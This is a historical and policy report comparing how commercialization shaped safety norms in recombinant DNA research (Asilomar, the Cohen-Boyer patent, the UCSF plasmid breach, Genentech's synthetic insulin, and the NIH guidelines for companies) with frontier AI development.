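# How commercialization changes the research norms of a safety-concerned field: molecular biology and AI compared

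## Molecular biology and AI: their safety norms and their commercialization

Molecular biology is the study of genes and the molecules through which they act. Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build computer systems that can do tasks for which people need intelligence. In both fields, leading researchers warned that their own work might be dangerous and proposed rules for it, and investors arrived while the rules were still new. Commercialization is the shift of a field's funding, jobs and ownership of results towards parties that expect to profit from them. A research norm is a shared expectation among researchers about how to behave, which they enforce mainly through reputation. Comparing the two fields helps show how commercialization affects such norms, especially those about safety.

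### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1984

The biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described these plans at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June one of her teachers there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg was indignant, but he asked colleagues for their opinion and then put off inserting the DNA into *E. coli*.

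In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, made the technique far simpler. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg began to get calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment" and had not thought about the danger. That summer participants at a conference on nucleic acids voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg.

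The committee replied with a public letter, which *Science* printed on 26 July 1974 (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*). Berg and ten co-signers, among them Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might produce antibiotic-resistant, toxic or cancer-causing organisms. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that all researchers observed it, including those who disagreed with it.

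The pause was meant to last until a conference could weigh the risks. On 24 February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California. Most were American scientists, but representatives of companies and government agencies also attended, as did 16 journalists (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The organizers limited the agenda to laboratory hazards, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The talks stalled until the last evening, when a group of lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. Overnight the organizers drafted a scheme that sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with matching containment, and listed a further class that nobody should yet attempt. Nearly everyone voted for it, but Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against. On 23 June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)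 issued guidelines based on the scheme, which were binding on the research it funded.

Boyer co-founded Genentech, a company built on the new technique, in the same year. Stanford had already applied for a patent on his and Cohen's method. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and none became law. In a 2011 interview that Grace reproduces, Berg attributed this to Genentech's founding and first stock issue, which he said had "obliterated the concerns" in Congress. The dates only partly support him, because the bills had already failed when Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980.

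In 1980 the Supreme Court held that inventors could patent new life forms, and Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities own the patents on inventions they had made with federal money. According to The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, the Act spurred universities to seek such patents and license them to private firms. Yih's *Recombinant DNA*, an article for the activist group Science for the People, put the combined paper value of four young companies (Biogen, Cetus, Genentech and Genex) at more than $500 million. The Multinational Monitor (1984) counted well over 100 biotechnology companies by March of that year, most less than three years old.

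### Artificial intelligence, 1956 to 2026

AI took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. For decades it remained a university subject that depended heavily on public and military grants. Its first commercial wave came in the early 1980s, when companies sold "expert systems", programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. Johnson (1984), in *Machinery of the Mind*, describes John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, at a terminal in the exhibition hall of that year's AI convention while start-ups showed their products. Kaplan (1984), in *The Industrialization of Artificial Intelligence*, told fellow researchers that the press, financiers and entrepreneurs had joined their "quiet, intellectual community" and that they could not return to the ivory tower.

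Biotechnology was the obvious precedent for the commercialization of AI. In *Knowledgeable Machines*, a book review of the period, Fox remarked that knowledge engineering was fashionable, as genetic engineering had been a few years before. Dickson (1984) compared the two fields in an *AI Magazine* article, *Comparing Artificial Intelligence and Genetic Engineering*. He saw few other cases of such an arcane academic subject reaching the market so fast, and he drew lessons for the AI industry from the fields' structural similarities and differences. One lesson concerned public unease. In a passage quoted by Hagemann (2017) in *The Parallel Fears Driving Perceptions of AI and Genomics*, Dickson warned that both names carried "the hint of meddling in areas best left alone". His main lesson was that the future would be good but would unfold differently from what people imagined. Dickson's purpose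 was to help an industry, rather than to examine how an industry affects researchers' conduct.

His main lesson applied to AI within a few years, when the market for expert systems collapsed. Companies invested heavily in AI again in the 2010s, once neural networks trained on large amounts of data began to work well. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. By late 2026 frontier AI companies, those that train the most capable general models, were worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the largest had revenues of tens of billions a year.

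In 2017, in the middle of this growth, AI researchers met at Asilomar and drew up 23 principles for beneficial AI. The organizers chose the venue because biologists had met there in 1975. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* points out that the AI researchers, unlike the biologists, had no agreement on which kinds of research are hazardous and how to limit them. In March 2023 more than 10,000 people signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but the leading companies did not pause.

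### Merton's norms and the five safety norms

The usual starting point for talk of norms in science is the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*. Science has no formal code, so Merton inferred its norms from scientists' common practices and attitudes, as BITSS's *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos* explains. He arrived at four:

- **Communal sharing**, which Merton called "communism": findings come out of social collaboration and belong to the community, though the discoverer keeps the credit.
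- **Universalism**: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, whoever makes it.
- **Disinterestedness**: scientists put the advance of knowledge before private gain. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses that Merton meant a feature of the institution and not a virtue of individuals. Scientists may be as selfish as anyone, provided that the institution makes selfish conduct costly.
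- **Organized scepticism**: the community withholds belief until it has examined the evidence.

These norms protect the reliability of knowledge, but none of them requires researchers to stop their work. A field whose researchers worry about the harm their results could do needs additional norms. This report uses five such norms to assess both molecular biology and AI.

1. *Pause or contain work of unknown hazard.* Biologists did this in 1974, before anyone had shown that a recombinant organism could hurt people. In AI the 2023 letter asked for the same thing and failed to get it.
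2. *Report hazards found.* Pollack's telephone call to Berg is an example from biology. In AI, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke publicly about the risks in May 2023, though he quit Google in order to do so freely.
3. *Share results so that others can check them.* Over 20 years some 50,000 scientists deposited DNA sequences in one public databank, according to openDemocracy, and any laboratory can compare a new sequence with all of them in moments. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model has learned, so that outsiders can run and test it.
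4. *Keep risk judgements apart from financial stakes.* Most of the biologists who judged the risks in 1975 worked in public institutions. OpenAI's founders gave a similar reason for starting it as a nonprofit: they wanted its research to be free of financial obligations.
5. *Accept outside review.* In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, which inspected laboratories at Harvard and MIT and sat through more than 100 hours of testimony. OpenAI let an outside nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release.

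Merton's norms and the safety norms often support each other. Pollack treated openness as a precaution when he said in 1971 that nobody should do the messiest experiments in secret and then present everyone else with the result at a press conference. But publishing a result that could be used to cause harm spreads the hazard, and communal sharing then conflicts with containment. Grace suggests that a meeting modelled on Asilomar might still be able to settle whether to publish potentially dangerous research. A pause can also conflict with organized scepticism, because the paused experiments may be the only way to find out how large a risk is. Fredrickson quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who remembered the puzzle of Asilomar as how anyone could determine the reality without experimenting.

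Commercialization makes these conflicts harder to judge from outside. When OpenAI declined to describe how it had trained GPT-4, it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications." Either reason alone would have led to the same silence, so outsiders can't tell from it which one mattered. Which details a company withholds, and from whom, can be better evidence. Safety is a good reason to keep hazardous details from people who might misuse them, but a poor reason to keep them from a trustworthy inspector. A company worried about competition also has reason to withhold harmless details that would help a rival. A company that withholds harmless details, or shuts out inspectors who have promised confidentiality, is therefore probably protecting its business.

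### What a comparison must allow for

The largest difference is who employed the researchers when they wrote the rules. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, describes the biologists as a network of university and nonprofit scientists, largely self-regulating and sharing one ethic. Companies attended Asilomar (the drug maker Eli Lilly sent someone because it sold insulin), but by Berg's account their scientists were years behind the academics. In AI, companies lead. Looking back in *Nature* in 2008, Berg stressed that scientists themselves had raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, and he thought it mattered that most of them had worked in public institutions and could therefore get together and speak. Once corporate scientists dominate a field, he warned, "it will simply be too late" to agree on rules with the public. Berg was writing about science in general. Quartz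 applied his point to AI, observing that most AI scientists, unlike the biologists of 1975, work for private companies. The astronomer Martin Rees argued in 2003 that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's would be far harder to reach in a larger community under commercial competition.

The NIH supplied most of the money for American biomedical research, so when it made the guidelines a condition of its grants, nearly every academic laboratory had to follow them. This condition did not cover companies, and establishing how far they complied requires regulatory records as well as Berg's memory. No public funder has had comparable influence over frontier AI companies, which are funded by investment and sales and write most of their own safety rules. NIH funding cannot fully explain the biologists' restraint, however, because they observed the 1974 pause without any funding condition requiring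 it.

Biotechnology companies also had a reason to publish that AI companies mostly lack. A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly in exchange for disclosing the invention, and The New Atlantis names Genentech among the companies that encouraged their scientists to publish once the patent rights were secure. AI companies rely far more on trade secrets, which are commercially valuable knowledge that they keep confidential. Training data and methods are hard to patent, and rivals can't easily reconstruct them from the finished product. Patent law therefore explains some of biology's openness, so biology may be a poor guide to how open AI companies will be.

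The capital a field requires affects who can check its work as well as who owns it. Watson said that the simplified gene-splicing procedure "needed only a child's mind to master", and a modest university laboratory could repeat what a company had done. Biotechnology companies still needed large sums to make products: Time reported that Cetus, ten years after its founding, was planning a share offering of $130 million. Training a frontier AI model takes computing equipment worth billions, so no university can independently replicate the work. The same cost keeps the number of such developers small, and a regulator would find a handful of companies easier to watch than hundreds of laboratories.

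Recombinant DNA research proved fairly safe, Grace reports, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines as the evidence came in. The precautions were therefore never tested against the danger they were meant to prevent. One precaution was to use a disabled strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to die outside the laboratory, but the strain turned out to be hardier than its makers believed. The history of biology thus shows that scientists will accept burdensome rules when a hazard is uncertain, but not whether those rules would have prevented a disaster. Estimates of the danger also fell during the same years that investment surged, and either change could have loosened the rules. In AI the size of the hazard is still in dispute, so when a company relaxes a precaution, the first step is to check whether the evidence about the risk had changed.

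## Gene splicing, 1974 to 1979: what the archives show

Stanford had already begun work on a patent for gene splicing when *Science* printed the call for a pause on 26 July 1974, though few people outside the university knew this. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the historian Doogab Yi (2025) uses private letters, patent files and oral histories to reconstruct how commercial interest entered the field during the pause.

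### A patent filed during the pause

In 1973 John Morrow, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog genes into *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the genes and transcribed them into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. This suggested that companies might one day use bacteria to make human proteins such as insulin. On 20 May 1974 the New York Times reported that the result held promise for medicine and farming, but did not mention hazards. Niels Reimers, of Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing, read the article and approached the scientists. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen also hesitated, until Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the profits from basic research to private industry.

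Cohen submitted a formal description of the invention on 24 June, a month before the letter that he and Boyer signed appeared. The letter asked scientists to defer certain experiments, and a patent application required none, so the two acts did not strictly conflict. But Reimers recognized that the inventors had a potential conflict of interest. He also had little time, because American law allowed only a year between publishing an invention and applying for a patent, and the first paper had appeared in November 1973. Stanford filed in November 1974, three months before the Asilomar conference.

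The application listed only Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Stanford's attorney, Bertram Rowland, therefore asked their co-authors to sign statements giving up any claim to be inventors. Morrow and Robert Helling refused. On 23 January 1975 Morrow wrote to Cohen and Boyer asking why he was not a co-inventor, and how they could patent methods when the NIH had paid for most of the work. He insisted that other scientists must be able to work on recombinant DNA "without restraint by your patent". Helling told Rowland that even the narrowest definition of the inventors had to include him, Morrow, Ronald Davis and Janet Mertz.

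Mertz, whose plans had alarmed Pollack in 1971, had a good claim to a share in the patent. In 1972 she and Davis, a young Stanford professor, showed that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves matching "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, which makes the pieces easy to join. Cohen and Boyer built on that result. Mertz had used it herself to join SV40 to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put the combined molecule into *E. coli*, she answered that she had sterilized it instead because of the hazard. That left the decisive experiment to Cohen and Boyer, who used no virus genes and so avoided the danger that had stopped her. Patents go to the people who complete an invention, so Mertz's restraint earned her no share in this one.

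Morrow also wrote to Berg, who was then preparing for Asilomar. On 10 February Reimers told a Stanford administrator that the university's biochemists were worried that other scientists might question Stanford's motives if it sought a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow". In Berg's office they discussed abandoning the patent, handing it to Research Corporation (a foundation that managed patents for universities) or going ahead. Stanford's lawyers gave an assurance that neither inventor would profit personally from the invention. Cohen defended the patent by arguing that income from publicly funded research should go to a nonprofit university rather than become a windfall for business. Neither the assurance nor Cohen's argument dealt with the companies that might grow out of the method. Boyer co-founded Genentech 14 months later, and Cohen, who thought joining it would damage his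 credibility, became an adviser to its competitor Cetus.

Yi, following Matthew Cobb's book *As Gods*, reports that Berg feared publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. He may well have been right, but because the patent was not publicized, most participants at Asilomar debated the technique's hazards without knowing that Stanford hoped to earn money from it, or that Cohen, who was voting, was a named inventor on the patent. The patent may not explain why Cohen voted against the rules, since Stanley Falkow, a plasmid researcher with no share in it, also complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. Had the other participants known of the patent, they could have judged for themselves whether it influenced Cohen's vote.

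It is unclear how many participants knew about the patent application. Yi writes in one place that awareness of the patent was not widespread during the conference, and in another that news of it circulated there. Helling recalled asking Cohen about the application at the meeting and getting no answer, but he wrote this down eight years later, in a letter to Stanford's patent attorney. *Rolling Stone*'s report on the conference described a man hiding behind his hat like a newly arrested mobster, and Cohen later admitted that he was the man. Most likely, rumours reached some participants but few knew the details.

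### Patent licences as a safety measure

Stanford told its critics that the patent would make the technique safer. In principle, Stanford could refuse or withdraw a licence if a company ignored the safety rules. Reimers hinted at this in an August 1974 letter to the NIH's patent manager, in which he promised that Stanford would use "utmost care" to prevent misuse. He also conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' responsible conduct, not patent rights.

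At a symposium at MIT in June 1976, someone asked whether DNA cloning was being patented, and some scientists accused Cohen of trying to control other people's research. Cohen replied that Stanford would require its industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Within days he wrote to Reimers that he would have "no objection" if the university dropped the patent.

The argument had some merit, because a condition in a licence could have extended the guidelines to companies. But the Patent Office accepted most of Stanford's claims in a first decision in March 1975 and did not issue the patent until December 1980, so Stanford had no patent to enforce in the years when scientists were least sure of the hazard. The patent would also have given Stanford little control over university laboratories. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, explains in his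 foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir that the agreement covering the patent gave the government a free licence for research. Stanford would also have lost income from each company it turned away, which would have given it a financial reason to be lenient.

Yi tests the claim against the race to clone insulin and finds little evidence that anyone effectively controlled how researchers used the technique. The main breach of the rules was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whose parent university shared the patent rights. This case tests the claim only indirectly, because UCSF's laboratories had NIH money and had to follow the guidelines with or without a licence. But it bears directly on Stanford's assumption that a university with a financial interest in gene splicing would police it conscientiously.

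### The insulin race and the plasmid pBR322

Insulin was an obvious first product. Diabetics injected insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions, and a company that could make human insulin in bacteria would have a large market. Howard Goodman and William Rutter's group at UCSF competed with Walter Gilbert's at Harvard and with Genentech, which did its early work in Boyer's laboratory. The UCSF group began with the rat gene. To copy it in bacteria, they had to attach it to a plasmid, and the guidelines allowed only plasmids that the NIH had certified as safe. In January 1977 just two were certified for mammalian DNA. The UCSF researchers preferred a new plasmid called pBR322, which two members of Boyer's laboratory had designed to make cloning easier and to spread less readily between bacteria.

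The fullest account of what happened next is Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written in 1997 for a US bioethics commission, which reprints much of a court's findings. The NIH's advisory committee met in Miami in mid-January and approved the plasmid pBR322 provisionally, pending more data. Boyer telephoned the news to his laboratory, and a colleague there telephoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher in Goodman's laboratory who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich did not know that the committee's approval was different from certification by the NIH's director. He told Rutter that he meant to go ahead, and Rutter agreed without checking. Ullrich was not alone in his confusion, since Peter Seeburg, who was cloning the rat growth hormone gene at UCSF, also used the plasmid too early.

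Accounts date the laboratory's discovery of its mistake to either 4 February or 1 March 1977, and Cook-Deegan uses both dates. The court record shows that the dates differ because people learned at different times. Ullrich and others at the bench heard at a meeting on 4 February that the NIH had not certified pBR322. Goodman heard it from an NIH official at a conference in Utah on 1 March, and he told Rutter on 4 March. According to UCSF's own report to the NIH, the researchers made no new clones after 4 February but went on growing and analysing existing ones until 3 March. On 2 March Ullrich confirmed that one of them contained the insulin gene. UCSF's biosafety committee could find "no satisfactory explanation" for the continued work. The first use of the plasmid was probably an honest mistake, but the work that continued after the 4 February meeting can't have been.

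The guidelines required the scientists in charge to report such problems to the NIH in writing. Rutter instead telephoned the agency's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, in mid-March. He later testified that he had meant to convey the fact but "not to create a need to disclose" it formally. The two men agreed that UCSF would destroy the clones. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria, on 19 March according to UCSF's report and on 5 March according to letters Rutter and Goodman wrote at the time. He kept the purified DNA. Rutter and Goodman sent each other identical registered letters on 22 and 25 March, recording that he had kept it and reasoning that any danger did not lie in "the DNA itself". At a trial in the 1990s, both men said they had destroyed the DNA after all, but the judge did not believe them.

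During the same weeks, Goodman was negotiating with companies. He telephoned Eli Lilly on 9 March. On 12 March, Genentech offered him research money, shares and consulting work. His notes from a call to Genentech on 15 March read in part: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Under the university's rules, inventors received half of the net income from their patents.

On 18 April the NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9. Three weeks later Rutter sent *Science* a paper that described four pieces of the rat insulin gene and named pMB9 as the plasmid used to clone them. The first cloning, with the better plasmid, had taken more than six weeks. UCSF announced its success at a press conference on 23 May, without mentioning the breach, and applied for a patent four days later.

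The doubts about the paper reached court when the university sued Lilly for infringing that patent. Lilly argued that the published data came from the forbidden clones. Gilbert, testifying as Lilly's expert, compared the paper with Ullrich's laboratory notes and found that three of the four pieces began and ended at the same points as pieces cloned in pBR322. The fourth matched other data from the pBR322 work. Gilbert's opinion alone would be weak evidence, because he had been UCSF's rival in the race and was testifying for Lilly. But Ullrich himself thought it highly unlikely that the fourth piece would have turned up twice by chance, and the university's own expert agreed. In 1995 the judge accepted Gilbert's conclusion and ruled the patent unenforceable because the university had misled the patent examiner.

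In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, reversed that part of the ruling. It agreed that pBR322 "appears to have been used", but held that naming the wrong plasmid would not have changed the examiner's decision, since the method worked with either one. It also held that a reasonable examiner would not have considered a breach of the NIH guidelines relevant. The university still lost the case on other grounds. The ruling weakens the argument for patents as a safety measure. A licence could impose safety conditions, but an inventor who broke the safety rules to get a result sooner could still obtain a valid patent on it.

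UCSF's internal controls were slow. David Martin, who chaired its biosafety committee, heard rumours from a technician in May, and the committee received only a partial account in June. The NIH office responsible for the guidelines first learned of the breach on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned to ask about it. Wade published the story on 30 September, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings in November. Rutter told the senators that commercial interests had not prompted the use of the plasmid. In 1995 a judge who had seen Goodman's notes found that Rutter had not been candid. Cook-Deegan thinks the delay may have affected national policy. Congress was considering bills to regulate the research that spring, and news of a breach could have helped one to pass.

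The breach seems to have endangered nobody. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322, used in weakened bacteria, was among the safest combinations available, and the NIH certified it on 7 July. Ullrich repeated the work with pMB9, which was less safe than the plasmid he had given up. But UCSF's scientists damaged the norms of reporting hazards and sharing accurate results. They kept the responsible NIH office uninformed and published a paper that misdescribed how they had obtained their data, which also misled anyone who wanted to check it.

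Martin thought money was at least part of the cause. He told Wade that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab has tainted interpersonal relations". But scientists also wanted the prestige of being first. Janet Hopson, who spent 95 days observing Boyer's laboratory, wrote that among the young researchers it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Goodman's recorded talks with Lilly and Genentech began only after Ullrich had found the insulin gene. The documents therefore connect commercial interests more closely with the concealment than with the original mistake.

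### Genentech's synthetic gene

Genentech avoided the problem of certified plasmids and high-containment laboratories by synthesizing the human insulin gene chemically. Cloning the natural gene required a laboratory of the highest containment level, P4, because DNA taken from human cells might carry unknown genes or dormant viruses. The strictest rules did not cover synthetic genes, because a synthetic gene contains only the sequence its makers have chosen.

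In February 1977 Boyer approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, who made synthetic DNA at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, about building an insulin gene under contract. Yi suggests that he did so because he had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects and because he did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. The wish to avoid a P4 laboratory is the more likely reason, since neither Goodman nor Rutter knew about the breach at UCSF in February. Riggs recalled decades later that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

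The team practised on somatostatin, a much smaller human hormone, and announced in December 1977 that bacteria had produced it. Insulin was harder, but its two chains have only 21 and 30 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so the chemists could make a synthetic gene. Genentech announced human insulin in September 1978. (Yi dates the press conference to 1979, but Science News published *Human Insulin* (1978) on 16 September 1978.) Lilly signed a contract to develop the product. Gilbert's team, which had gone to a P4 laboratory in Britain, managed to clone only rat genes there. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) records that Genentech's insulin became the first commercial health product of the new technology.

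Genentech's method satisfied the purpose of the rules as well as their wording. Regulators had required P4 laboratories because nobody knew what natural human DNA might carry, and the synthetic gene removed that uncertainty. A bacterium that made a human hormone might still cause harm if it settled in someone's gut, wherever its gene had come from. But Genentech's gene was safer than its competitors' with respect to the danger that most worried the people who wrote the guidelines.

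The method also gave a large commercial reward for getting around a restriction. Competitors who kept to natural DNA had to wait for space in a P4 laboratory, while Genentech could work in an ordinary one. Academic scientists could not switch so easily, because many of them wanted to learn how natural genes work, and a synthetic gene could teach them little about that. The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) says in a case study of synthetic insulin that university researchers have to balance commercial projects against training students and answering scientific questions, while companies do not. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen, whom Yi quotes, complains that Genentech's triumph then overshadowed the credit due to those who had worked out how insulin genes function.

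A safety rule that leaves room for a safer method can thus give companies a commercial reason to develop one. This works only if the new method reduces the hazard rather than merely falling outside the rule's definition of it. Soon afterwards, for example, the UCLA physician Martin Cline sought permission to treat patients with new genes and proposed cutting the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan judges that this would have made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work.

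### Did profit displace safety, or did the hazard fade?

Yi concludes that commerce overshadowed safety. By the late 1970s, he argues, molecular biologists had largely stopped debating responsible research and were arguing about how regulation and patents affected competition and life in the laboratory. The timing partly supports this reading. Stanford filed its patent in 1974, long before anyone had good evidence that the research was safe, so reassuring data can't explain why commercial interest began when it did.

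Walters explains the loss of concern differently: the NIH committee revised its rules as research produced data. He estimates that the precautions delayed the field by two or three years at most. If he is right, safety faded from the debate because of what researchers had learned, and they would have become less worried even if nobody had stood to make money.

Cook-Deegan argues that the risks looked more and more speculative while the rewards grew, and he doubts that scientists would have tolerated heavier rules for long. He also reports a case that is evidence against assuming that scientists who doubted the risks broke the rules. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had helped write the guidelines, called the dangers "imaginary". When critics accused him of breaking the guidelines, investigators found missing paperwork and a misleading statement to Harvard's biosafety committee, but no unsafe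 or forbidden experiments. Scheffler (2025) questions whether safety and commerce were in conflict at all, arguing that the hazard debates enabled the biotechnology industry instead of hindering research. Genentech's choice of a synthetic gene fits his view well.

These readings are partly compatible, and the documents favour a mixture of them. Commercial interest was present from the first months of the pause, but Cook-Deegan knows of no violation between the 1974 letter and the guidelines. The recorded breach came later, when researchers had a gene of great scientific and commercial value within reach and saw the remaining obstacle as a formality. By then, doubts about the hazard and hopes of profit both gave researchers reason to go ahead. Letters can show that a scientist had both, but they seldom show which one decided what he did.

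Archives are best at showing who knew what, and when. Goodman's notes and the registered letters are more reliable than their authors' court testimony nearly 20 years later. But the reasons such papers survive and reach historians also bias the record. The university and the NIH both investigated UCSF in 1977, and the letters and company negotiations became public only because the university later sued Lilly and had to hand over its files. Much of what historians know about the Cohen-Boyer patent likewise comes from documents that lawyers collected to defend it. There is no comparable evidence for most other laboratories of the period, so nobody can say whether UCSF was unusual in breaking the rules or whether others also broke them but never went to court.

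## How biotechnology companies came under the safety rules

The UCSF scientists who used an uncertified plasmid in 1977 broke rules that came with their NIH grants. A company working in its own laboratory with its own money could have done the same without breaking any federal rule, because the NIH's only sanction was to restrict or withdraw its grants.

Binding safety rules were unusual in research. Peterson (2010) explains in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that in 1970 American scientists mostly decided for themselves how to run their laboratories. The main exceptions were work with radioactive materials, tumour viruses and human subjects.

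Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines for the research they funded, which left privately funded research as the main gap. A committee of federal agencies looked for an existing law that would cover it. In March 1977 the committee concluded that no law or combination of laws clearly covered all recombinant DNA research, and it recommended a new one.

### The failed bills

Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the first bill in February 1977. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes proposals that ranged from a total moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill, S. 1217, on 1 April 1977. It was originally meant to extend common rules to everyone, but Kennedy then rewrote it radically.

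Academic scientists led the opposition. On 23 February the NIH invited leading researchers to read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they soon lost any remaining indifference. He was not a detached observer, since his own agency had alerted them to the penalties. Scientists and their societies appealed strongly to Congress, and legislators' enthusiasm cooled over the next year and a half. The bills' supporters also disagreed about whether a federal law should stop towns and states from setting stricter rules. S. 1217 and its main counterpart in the House both got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

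Companies also wanted to avoid a statute, but the scientists who lobbied hardest already had to follow the guidelines. They were defending their freedom from penalties and local control, and their lobbying left companies without binding rules. That lobbying explains the bills' failure better than the rise of Genentech, which was Berg's explanation.

In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a much weaker bill, S. 2234, which would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work in genetic engineering. Congress took no action on it. Academic scientists' efforts to protect themselves from regulation are a poor explanation this time, because the bill did not apply to laboratories that the guidelines already covered. Legislators may have lost their fear of the research or gained an interest in the industry, but the regulatory record does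 not show which.

### The voluntary scheme for companies

In May 1979 the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a panel of mostly outside experts, voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making compliance with the NIH guidelines compulsory for institutions without NIH funding. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, decided to keep developing a voluntary scheme instead, and the NIH added it to the guidelines in January 1980. The fullest assessment from the period is *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a chapter of a 1981 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress.

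A company that took part set up an institutional biosafety committee like those the guidelines required at universities. The committee reviewed the company's experiments, and the company registered those experiments with the NIH. The university committees needed at least five members, a fifth of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Members could not review a project in which they had a direct financial interest. In a company, however, most of the committee could be employees, whose jobs depended on the firm's success even if they had no stake in the project under review.

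Registration could expose companies' trade secrets, because the Freedom of Information Act let anyone request government records. The NIH therefore allowed a company to show its papers to a government information officer before submitting them. If the officer thought the law would require their release, he returned them. This let a company withhold information relevant to safety by calling it a trade secret, even when the government disagreed. The advisory committee also discussed companies' applications in closed meetings. Some members stayed away because they objected to the secrecy, so the committee lost part of its expertise.

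The strictest control was on volume. Nobody who followed the guidelines could grow more than 10 litres of recombinant culture without the NIH's permission. University experiments usually needed less, but a pilot plant needed at least 100 litres and a factory needed thousands. To get permission, a company had to show that the DNA was "rigorously characterized" and free of harmful sequences. The NIH made that judgement itself and required a new approval for each further increase in volume. At first, companies also had to describe their laboratory practices and containment equipment. From September 1980, they only had to state the containment level they would work at, and their own biosafety committees judged whether their facilities met it.

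The NIH had made at least one inspection under the earlier procedure. Under the new one, members of the advisory committee might visit a plant, but only to gather information. If they found a company breaking the rules, the NIH could not penalize it. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, told her colleagues in June 1980 that voluntary compliance was "the worst of all possible worlds". She feared that the committee was giving companies its approval without having any authority over them. The committee also lacked the knowledge to judge factories. It began reviewing large-scale applications in September 1979 but had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981.

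The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, and Johnson wrote a year later that most had decided to comply. With so few inspections, the lack of known violations is weak evidence of compliance. But companies had reasons to comply. A court would probably have treated the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care if someone sued over an accident, and a scandal could have revived the bills in Congress. Drug makers already took similar precautions to keep their products from being contaminated. The study raised more concern about newcomers, who had not lived through the years when legislation seemed inevitable and might take shortcuts to catch up.

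Companies did face binding law when they sold a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a new application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even if the drug was identical to an approved one. The FDA's powers protected the people who took the drug, but they probably did not cover the risks that production posed to workers and neighbours, which had been the original worry about recombinant organisms.

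Conflict over confidentiality continued long afterwards. BIO, the industry's trade association, argued in the 2000s that if the NIH released companies' confidential information, investors would stop financing products years from approval. BIO could cite the NIH in support, which had made a similar argument in a court brief in January 2001. Companies thus accepted a form of outside review on condition that most other outsiders could not see the information reviewed.

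### Why the NIH relaxed the guidelines

While officials were extending the guidelines to companies, they were also loosening them for everyone. The main steps, as Johnson, Fredrickson and the Office of Technology Assessment describe them, were these:

| In force from | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exemptions for many experiments, lower containment for others, and a formal procedure for further revisions |
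| January 1980 | Lower containment for much of the work in *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies, with notice to a local committee instead of the NIH for most of it |
| November 1980 | An end to federal registration and review for about 97% of permitted experiments |
| July 1981 | Exemption of most research using K-12 and a few other hosts |
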